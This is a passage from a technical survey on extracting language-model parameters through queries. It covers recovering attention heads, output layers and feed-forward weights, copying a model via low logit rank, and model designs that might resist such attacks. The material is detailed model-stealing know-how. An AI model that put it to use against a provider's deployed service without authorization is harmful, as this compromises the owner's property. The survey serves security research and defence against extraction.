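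If the exponent is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough for any given relative error, however large the matrix, but below 1/2 the required rank grows in proportion to the matrix's size. An untrained OLMo model had an exponent of only 0.374. It had the same kind of output layer as the trained model, so the trained model's low rank must come from training rather than from that layer.

But the trained models are only just above the threshold. At α = 0.536, the bound on the relative error of a rank-k approximation falls as k^(−0.036), so halving the bound requires making k more than 200 million times as large. Approximate low rank is therefore a much weaker property here than the exact low rank of a head's score matrix, which has rank at most r.

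Even so, the approximation is good enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues expressed a target prompt as a weighted combination of other histories, then applied the same weights to the model's logits after those histories. This produced coherent continuations of the target, even when the other histories were scrambled nonsense. The predictions were closer to the model's own than an earlier training checkpoint's were. However, to find the weights, they had to query the model on the target prompt followed by various futures, so only the generation step avoided querying the target.

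The three kinds of low rank concern different matrices:

| Matrix | Limit on its rank | What a learner gains |
|---|---|---|
| Score matrix of one head | Head dimension r | Fewer queries to find that matrix |
| Next-token logits for many prompts | Width d | The width, and the output matrix up to a change of basis |
| Logits for many histories and futures | None from the architecture, but approximately low after training | An approximate copy of the whole model |

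A model of width 4,096 has next-token logits of rank 4,096 whether its heads have dimension 64 or 128, so the output layer reveals nothing about r.

### Learning a copy from logits

A second paper by Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, gives an algorithm that copies a model in polynomial time if the model is close enough to logit rank k. The learner must be able to submit any sequence of tokens and see the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. The algorithm guarantees a limit on the total variation distance between the copy and the original, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of texts.

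The algorithm chooses reference histories of each length and records their logits on a set of test futures. To generate text, the copy expresses the text so far as a weighted combination of reference histories, then combines their logits with the same weights to get the next-token probabilities. It solves for the weights at all positions together and limits their size, because updating them one token at a time could make them grow exponentially.

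The learner then compares the copy with the original on newly sampled texts. If the two differ, it adds a future where they differ to the test set and starts again. Each failed comparison reveals a direction that the earlier tests missed. There are only k directions, so at most about k comparisons fail at each position, up to logarithmic factors.

The learner needs queries because random samples aren't enough. Even a model of logit rank two can encode the noisy parity problem. In this problem, the learner has to find which bits of a string determine whether a sum is odd or even, although some of the answers it sees are wrong. Most researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve it from random samples.

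Real models don't yet meet the theorem's conditions, which require the average error of a rank-k approximation to be at most 1/k^C for a sufficiently large constant C. In OLMo2-1b the error fell only as 1/k^0.1, so ten times the rank reduced it by about a fifth. A simplified version of the algorithm nevertheless produced readable sentences with rank 4,000 on TinyStories-8M, a very small model of children's stories.

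Even if the conditions held, the learner would not obtain any attention parameters, because the copy consists of reference histories, test futures and recorded logits, and has no heads. Mamba models, which don't use attention, also showed low logit rank. The theorem provides an approximate copy in the sense used at the start, not the parameter recovery that the theorems about heads provide.

### Tokens instead of arbitrary vectors

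No published attack has recovered an attention head from a deployed service. In June 2026 Khilar still described the attack on the output layer as limited to that layer. The theorems about heads assume several things that services don't provide, including the freedom to submit any vector.

The single-head algorithm submits vectors such as a + b, but a customer can submit only the vectors that the model assigns to tokens. A customer who knows these vectors can still recover one head. For the input x_s, x_t, the scores differ by (x_s − x_t)ᵀWx_t, which is a rank-one measurement of W. Varying x_s with x_t fixed gives Wx_t, and repeating this for d linearly independent choices of x_t gives W, provided the vocabulary has more than d token vectors in general position.

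Low rank still reduces the number of queries. Once the learner knows Wx_t for r tokens, each further x_t needs only r + 1 queries. The learner can reuse the same r + 1 first tokens for each x_t, because subtracting one measurement from another gives (x_s − x_s′)ᵀWx_t, where x_s − x_s′ doesn't depend on x_t.

However, a deployed model's token vectors are secret. For any invertible matrix C, replacing every x by Cx, W by C⁻ᵀWC⁻¹ and v by C⁻ᵀv leaves all the outputs unchanged, so the outputs no longer determine the entries of W.

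With several heads, Kim and Kim's matching step also fails when inputs must be tokens, because a vector built from the sum of two probes will hardly ever be a token's vector. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues offer a version for a fixed vocabulary. The attack on the output layer avoids the problem because it needs only varied prompts, not chosen hidden vectors.

### Many layers

A single layer's answer to a two-token query contains one sigmoid, which the learner can invert. In a deep model, later layers transform that answer before it reaches the output, and the learner doesn't know the inputs to those layers. Konda's uniqueness theorem for softmax stacks doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't cover residual connections or feed-forward layers and doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

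After recovering E up to a rotation, the customer can calculate the final hidden vector for any prompt, up to the same rotation. This gives the outputs of the last layer but not its inputs, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to work backwards past the non-linear functions.

Khilar argues that the obstacle to recovering parameters is identifiability, not the lack of a clever method. In a toy model of width 64, the inputs to a feed-forward layer with 32 hidden units span only eight dimensions. The layer's first weight matrix has 2,048 entries, and 32 × (64 − 8) = 1,792 of its degrees of freedom act only on directions that no input uses, so changing them has no effect on any output. This limits parameter recovery, but it wouldn't prevent anyone from finding an equivalent function. How much of a deployed model is hidden in this way depends on how many dimensions its layers' inputs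 occupy, which can't be determined from the toy model.

### Residual connections and normalisation

With a scalar output, a residual connection adds a term bᵀw, where b is the last token and w is the read-out vector. One-token queries then reveal only the sum v + w, so the single-head algorithm can't find v, which it needs to isolate the sigmoid.

Kim and Kim's interpolation solves this problem for a single layer, though they don't present it for that purpose. Their learner subtracts the output for b alone from the output for a longer input that also ends in b, so the residual term cancels. The remaining answers determine both aᵀv and aᵀWb, so the learner no longer needs to know v beforehand, but it must query each one-token output instead of calculating it from v. In a deep model, residual connections also carry each layer's output past the layers above it, and no query algorithm handles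 that case.

Normalisation removes the learner's control over vector length. With RMSNorm, a vector and its double produce the same answer. If the learner submits only vectors of one fixed length, RMSNorm only multiplies them by a known constant. These vectors still suffice to recover v and W for one head when outputs are exact. But normalisation cancels the differences in token vector length that made recovery robust to noise.

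LayerNorm, an older alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates, which removes the component along one direction. Carlini and colleagues used this to distinguish the two. After they subtracted the average logit vector from each logit vector, models with LayerNorm appeared to have one dimension fewer, while models with RMSNorm didn't. They found that ada and babbage use LayerNorm. Normalisation makes the heads harder to recover, but it reduces the ambiguity in E.

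### Limited and sampled outputs

Commercial outputs are also less accurate than the theorems require. Carlini and colleagues' most precise method recovers logits to 23 bits, a relative error of about 10⁻⁷. This precision was more than enough to find the rank of a large matrix, but the error is about sixty times the 2 × 10⁻⁹ that was tolerable in the earlier example of one noisy head. Several heads usually require even greater precision.

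The problem is far harder when a service returns only sampled text. A learner can estimate a probability by repeating a prompt and counting how often a token appears, but the error falls only with the square root of the number of samples. For a probability near one half, reducing the error to 2 × 10⁻⁹ would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ samples. If the service always returns its most likely token and offers no logit bias, repeating the prompt adds no information.

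## Architectures that might resist parameter recovery

After the attack on the output layer, providers changed what customers could see. A designer could instead change the attention layer so that its weights would be hard to recover even with generous access. We judge such designs under the access assumed in the earlier theorems, where the learner may submit any real vectors and receives one exact number, computed at the last token. A design may then hide the layer's parameters, its behaviour, both or neither.

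### Raising the head dimension

Low-rank heads take fewer queries to recover, so a larger head dimension makes recovery harder, but it doesn't prevent it. A full-rank score matrix has d²/(r(2d − r)) times as many unknowns as one of rank r, which is about 16 times as many at width d = 4,096 and head dimension r = 128. Comparing two tokens at full rank also takes 4,096 multiplications instead of 128, or 32 times as many. The owner has to do this extra computation on every request, while the learner has to recover the head only once.

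In practice a designer who enlarges the heads would probably use fewer of them. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025), in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, report that nearly all Transformers have H = d/r heads, a rule that libraries such as PyTorch build in. With this rule the score matrices of a layer have

H × r(2d − r) = d(2d − r)

independent numbers in total, which falls as r rises. The table shows the effect at width 4,096. It uses the column-and-row scheme for several heads and the original algorithm for one.

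| Heads H | Head dimension r | Independent numbers in the score matrices | Queries | Longest input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 33,292,288 | 133,169,025 | 129 |
| 32 | 128 | 33,030,144 | 132,120,513 | 65 |
| 8 | 512 | 31,457,280 | 125,829,105 | 17 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 16,781,312 | 2 |

Merging 32 heads into one full-rank head therefore cuts the queries needed to about an eighth. It also removes the need to separate the heads, the step that made Kim and Kim's algorithm so sensitive to rounding. For a whole layer with a fixed number of weights, raising the head dimension makes recovery easier.

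### What low rank costs a model

There may still be good reasons to raise the head dimension. Amsel and colleagues prove that small heads can severely limit what an attention layer computes. In the published models they list, the head dimension stayed between 64 and 256 while the width grew from 512 in 2017 to as much as 18,432.

Their main example is nearest-neighbour search. The input is a set of points x₁, ..., x_N and a search point y, all of length one, and the correct output is the xᵢ closest to y. Since ‖xᵢ − y‖² = 2 − 2xᵢᵀy, the closest point is the one with the largest dot product. A single head can find it with W = cI, where I is the identity matrix and c is large. For the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the search point (0.8, 0.6), c = 50 gives scores of 40 and 30. The first point then receives a weight of 0.99995, and a head whose value-output product is I returns almost exactly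 (1, 0).

The identity matrix has full rank. A head of dimension one has W = kqᵀ, so the score of xᵢ is (kᵀxᵢ)(qᵀy), and the head can't distinguish two points with the same component along k. More heads can look along more directions, but Amsel and colleagues show that this is a very inefficient substitute. They take two perpendicular points and a search point, all in random directions, and measure the average squared error. A model that always returns the midpoint has an error of 1/2. To get below a certain constant divided by d + 1, a layer with heads of dimension r ≤ d − 3 needs more than

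C × 2 to the power d − (r + 1) log₂(2d/r)

heads, where C is a constant. For the width and head dimension of the original Transformer, the exponent is 252. The bound becomes useless once r reaches about half of d. If the permitted error stays fixed as the width grows, the required number of heads grows at least as a power of d/r, and the power is larger for smaller errors.

The proof relies on symmetry. Nearest-neighbour search treats all directions alike, whereas each head's attention weights depend on the points only through a projection onto r dimensions. The bound holds even if the weights are an arbitrary function of that projection and y, so rotary encoding and biases don't help. For a more complicated target, a sum of 2d² + 1 biased nearest-neighbour searches, even an error of 1/40 requires exponentially many low-rank heads or exponentially large output weights.

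Depth can compensate for low rank in some cases. A random head of dimension one chooses the closer of two points slightly more often than chance. Amsel and colleagues use a second attention layer to take a majority vote among such heads. This requires on the order of d³/ε² heads for an error of ε. Their construction handles only two points and adds position labels to the tokens. They conjecture that no low-rank Transformer of fixed size works for every number of points.

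They also trained complete Transformers, with feed-forward layers, on a version of the task with 16 points in 64 dimensions. A single layer learned it accurately only with full-rank heads. A five-layer model with heads of dimension 32 did no better than a one-layer model with one full-rank head, even though the one-layer model had far fewer attention weights. In another experiment, 12-layer models of width 48 had to infer a linear function of 20 variables from 40 examples in the prompt. Models with one or two heads did much better than models with 8 or 16, though all had the same number of parameters. With eight heads, each head has dimension 6, well below the number of variables.

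Amsel and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that these tasks use data spread evenly in all directions, unlike text. The results are a reason to test larger heads for accuracy, and they count against shrinking heads to slow down a learner. Shrinking heads also adds few unknowns, less than one per cent when going from 32 heads to 64 in the table above.

### Sharing keys between heads

In many recent models, attention heads share projections, mainly to save memory. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own query projection, but several heads share the same key and value projections. In latent attention, the layer first compresses each token to c numbers, and every head computes its keys from those. This sharing might make the weights harder to recover.

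The following count is not from a published theorem, covers only the score matrices and ignores rotary encoding. If all keys pass through a shared c × d matrix C, head h has the key projection K_h = B_hC, where B_h has r rows and c columns. Its score matrix is

W_h = CᵀM_h, where M_h = B_hᵀQ_h.

The columns of every W_h lie in the same c-dimensional space, spanned by the rows of C. Choosing a c-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes c(d − c) numbers. Within it, each M_h is a c × d matrix of rank r, which takes r(d + c − r) numbers. The total is

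c(d − c) + Hr(d + c − r).

The formula requires r ≤ c and Hr ≥ c. If Hr < c, the heads' columns can't span the shared space, and part of C has no effect. If c = d, nothing is compressed and the formula reduces to Hr(2d − r), the earlier count for separate heads.

Grouped-query attention is the case c = r, applied to each group separately. With G groups, the total is Gr(d − r) + Hrd.

The table uses realistic sizes from GPT-3, which Amsel and colleagues list as having width 12,288 and 96 heads of dimension 128. It compares separate keys with several hypothetical ways of sharing them. In the last row, the queries also pass through a shared space, of dimension c′ = 1,536.

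| Arrangement | Formula | Independent numbers | Share of first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys for each head | Hr(2d − r) | 300,417,024 | 100% |
| 12 groups of eight heads | Gr(d − r) + Hrd | 169,672,704 | 56% |
| Shared key space, c = 512 | c(d − c) + Hr(d + c − r) | 161,742,848 | 54% |
| One key projection for all heads | r(d − r) + Hrd | 152,551,424 | 51% |
| Shared key and query spaces | c(d − c) + c′(d − c′) + Hr(c + c′ − r) | 46,137,344 | 15% |

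Sharing keys removes almost half of the unknowns, and sharing both removes most of them. A learner can use this by modifying the column-and-row scheme. Suppose c = 512 and the learner measures W_hb for six choices of b. Interpolation returns the result for all 96 heads at once, and these 576 vectors are typically enough to span the shared space. Any later column of W_h lies in that space, so it takes at most 512 measurements instead of 12,288. Once the learner has 128 columns for each head, the remaining columns need only 128 measurements each, as before. By this count, the total falls from about 1.2 billion queries to 650 million.

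Sharing key projections also leaves fewer weights undetermined, so it doesn't protect them from recovery. When eight heads use the same key projection, all eight query projections have to cancel any change of basis in it, so the group has one free r × r matrix instead of eight. In an attention layer the size of GPT-3's, the number of parameters that no query can determine falls from 1,572,864 to 196,608.

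### Redundant heads and biases

A designer could add redundant heads, for example by splitting one head into two with the same score matrix. This hides how the value vector was divided between the two heads, but it doesn't hide any of the model's behaviour, because the canonical representation merges them.

Redundant heads barely slow the learner down either. Consider a model of width 512 with eight real heads and eight duplicates. If the learner knows only that there are at most 16 distinct heads, Kim and Kim's algorithm takes 16,777,185 queries, about twice as many as without the duplicates. A learner that can adapt its queries to earlier answers avoids nearly all of the extra queries. Its first interpolation takes 32 queries and shows that there are only eight distinct heads, so every later one needs just 16. The total is then 8,388,609, only 16 more than without the duplicates. The owner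 has to compute twice as many heads for every customer.

Nearly equal heads are harder to recover separately when outputs contain errors, because telling them apart requires many more digits of precision. But if two heads' score matrices differ only slightly, a single head with the sum of their value vectors behaves almost identically to the pair on tokens of moderate length. Someone who wants a usable copy therefore has less need to separate the heads as they become more similar.

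Biases in the feed-forward layer break the subtraction trick used in the first recovery theorems, but in general they don't hide the parameters or the behaviour. Wang and colleagues already handle such biases for a single attention head.

### Smooth activation functions

Classic attacks on feed-forward networks find the kinks where ReLU units switch on. Many Transformers instead use GELU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but are smooth, so they have no kinks. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) shows that smooth activations leak information in another way.

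Consider one output of a feed-forward layer whose hidden units have weight vectors w_j, biases β_j and output weights α_j. With activation function φ, its matrix of second derivatives at an input x is the sum over all units of

α_j φ″(w_jᵀx + β_j) × w_jw_jᵀ.

For ReLU, φ″ is zero except at the kink, but for a smooth activation it is generally non-zero, so the matrix of second derivatives is a weighted sum of the rank-one matrices w_jw_jᵀ. Different outputs give different weights to the same rank-one matrices, and the learner can recover these matrices from several such sums.

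For example, suppose two outputs have the second-derivative matrices

H₁ = [3 1; 1 1] and H₂ = [0 −1; −1 −1].

H₁ + H₂ is [3 0; 0 0], which has rank one and gives the direction (1, 0). H₁ − 2H₂ is [3 3; 3 3], which also has rank one and gives (1, 1). No other combination that includes H₁ has rank one, so these are the directions of the two hidden units. Their order remains unknown, and so do their signs, because (−w)(−w)ᵀ = wwᵀ.

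Real layers have more hidden units than input coordinates, so this simple elimination isn't enough. Hasan and Vassilev instead search numerically for a set of directions that reproduces all the mixtures at once. They estimate second derivatives from differences between nearby outputs, such as

(g(x + he_i) − 2g(x) + g(x − he_i))/h²,

where h is a small step. All the entries together take 2d² + 1 queries. The layer returns a whole vector each time, so the learner can form as many mixtures as the output dimensions support without querying again.

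They assume more access than a customer has. Their learner submits vectors directly to one feed-forward layer, after normalisation, and reads its raw output. They suggest this could happen where a service runs parts of a model on separate machines. The learner also knows the layer's dimensions and activation function.

Tests of the method used 8,193 queries on small image classifiers of width 64, with 128 hidden units per layer. Counting the unknowns shows that at least five mixtures are necessary. With four, the search reproduced the measured curvature well but found none of the true directions, so a good fit doesn't prove that the weights are right. With 16, it recovered 86.7 per cent of the directions in GELU layers and 91.1 per cent in SiLU layers. A direction counts as recovered if its cosine with the true one is at least 0.90, which allows an error of up to about 26 degrees. These results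 are clear evidence of leakage, but they fall far short of the exact recovery that the theorems about attention provide.

Hasan and Vassilev could still use the approximate directions to copy the layer. They kept the directions fixed, fitted the layer's other parameters with 12,000 further queries, and put the resulting layer into the original classifier. The modified classifier gave the same answer as the original on 92.8 per cent of test images with GELU and 95.0 per cent with SiLU. Hasan and Vassilev note that such agreement doesn't by itself show that the internal weights are correct. They also copied only this layer, and the rest of the classifier was the original.

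Rounding the outputs to four decimal places stopped the attack only when the step h was small. With h = 0.01, the average cosine fell from about 0.92 to 0.33, and no direction passed the threshold. With h = 0.3, the average cosine returned to 0.92. The step size matters because rounding changes each output by up to 0.00005, and the formula divides the combined error by h². For a diagonal entry, the resulting error can reach 2 when h = 0.01 but only about 0.002 when h = 0.3. Random noise of similar size also stopped the attack at the small step, and the larger step again restored it. Longer tokens overcame rounding for a single attention head in much the same way.

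Hasan and Vassilev leave gated layers such as SwiGLU to future work, although many large language models use them. Each hidden unit in these layers multiplies two different functions of the input, so the second derivatives mix both sets of weights. Normalisation inside the queried part would also complicate the method by adding its own curvature. At width 4,096, one set of second derivatives would take 33,554,433 queries, and the numerical search would involve thousands of hidden units instead of 128.

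The table sets out what each change conceals and how far the attacks of 2026 deal with it.

| Design change | What it hides | Attacks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate heads | How duplicates divide their value vectors | Kim and Kim recover the merged heads |
| Nearly equal heads, inexact outputs | The separate heads, but little of their joint behaviour | Kim and Kim need many more digits |
| Biases in a ReLU layer | Nothing in general | Wang and colleagues handle one head |
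| GELU or SiLU | The kinks that older attacks use | Hasan and Vassilev find approximate directions, given direct access to the layer |
| Gated feed-forward layers | Not established | Outside the curvature attack |
| Rounded outputs | Fine detail in parameters and behaviour | Larger steps or longer tokens can compensate |

### Could recovery be provably hard?

These obstacles apply only to particular algorithms, so a better one could remove them. A designer would prefer a proof that no algorithm can recover the parameters efficiently. The lower bounds for attention heads in the earlier sections don't provide such a proof, because they grow only in proportion to the number of unknowns.

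Cryptography offers stronger results for other functions. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no polynomial-time algorithm can tell it apart from a random function, even by querying it. No algorithm can predict a random function's value at an input it hasn't queried, so an algorithm that learned to predict a pseudorandom function could tell the two apart. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that pseudorandom functions are therefore hard to learn even with membership queries. If factoring certain products of two primes is hard, circuits with only five layers of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions.

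*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) extends this argument to ReLU networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every ReLU network of a certain fixed depth from queries, even if it only has to approximate the network on Gaussian inputs. Under one of these assumptions, the result holds at depth six.

This extends to Transformers because attention only applies the value projection when the input is a single token. On such inputs, a stack of Transformer layers without residual connections acts as an ordinary deep ReLU network, so an efficient algorithm for learning all such stacks would also learn all deep ReLU networks.

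This result doesn't make a trained language model safe, because it concerns the hardest choice of weights, which training may never produce. It also concerns computing time, not the number of queries. A learner with unlimited time could try every setting of finite-precision weights and keep one that fits a moderate number of random examples. That setting would probably predict most new examples correctly.

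There are lower bounds on the number of queries needed to learn functions that behave like a secret password, such as the small networks that Jagielski and colleagues constructed. A Transformer could contain such a network in its feed-forward layers, and a learner would be very unlikely to discover it. The network's behaviour would be hidden along with its parameters, but ordinary inputs would almost never trigger that behaviour, so a copy without the network would serve customers just as well.

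### Copying without the parameters

Someone who wants only a model's abilities can train an approximate copy on its answers to ordinary inputs. This method is unaffected by duplicate heads, shared keys and undetermined bases, which it does not need to identify. Rounding the outputs has little effect if they remain precise enough for customers to use.

A layer of low-rank heads may need an enormous number of them to imitate one full-rank head, but this offers little protection because the person training the copy can use full-rank heads too. In Amsel and colleagues' experiments, training on examples easily produced a solution much like W = cI, so the function that most sharply separates high rank from low rank is also easy to copy with the right architecture.

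No comparable guarantee covers multi-head attention in general. Bhattamishra and colleagues ask whether queries are enough to learn a close approximation when the parameters can't be identified, and whether a learner could guarantee a small average error on inputs from a known distribution. Kim and Kim answer the first question for one layer with exact outputs, since the canonical representation from their algorithm computes the same function as the original layer.
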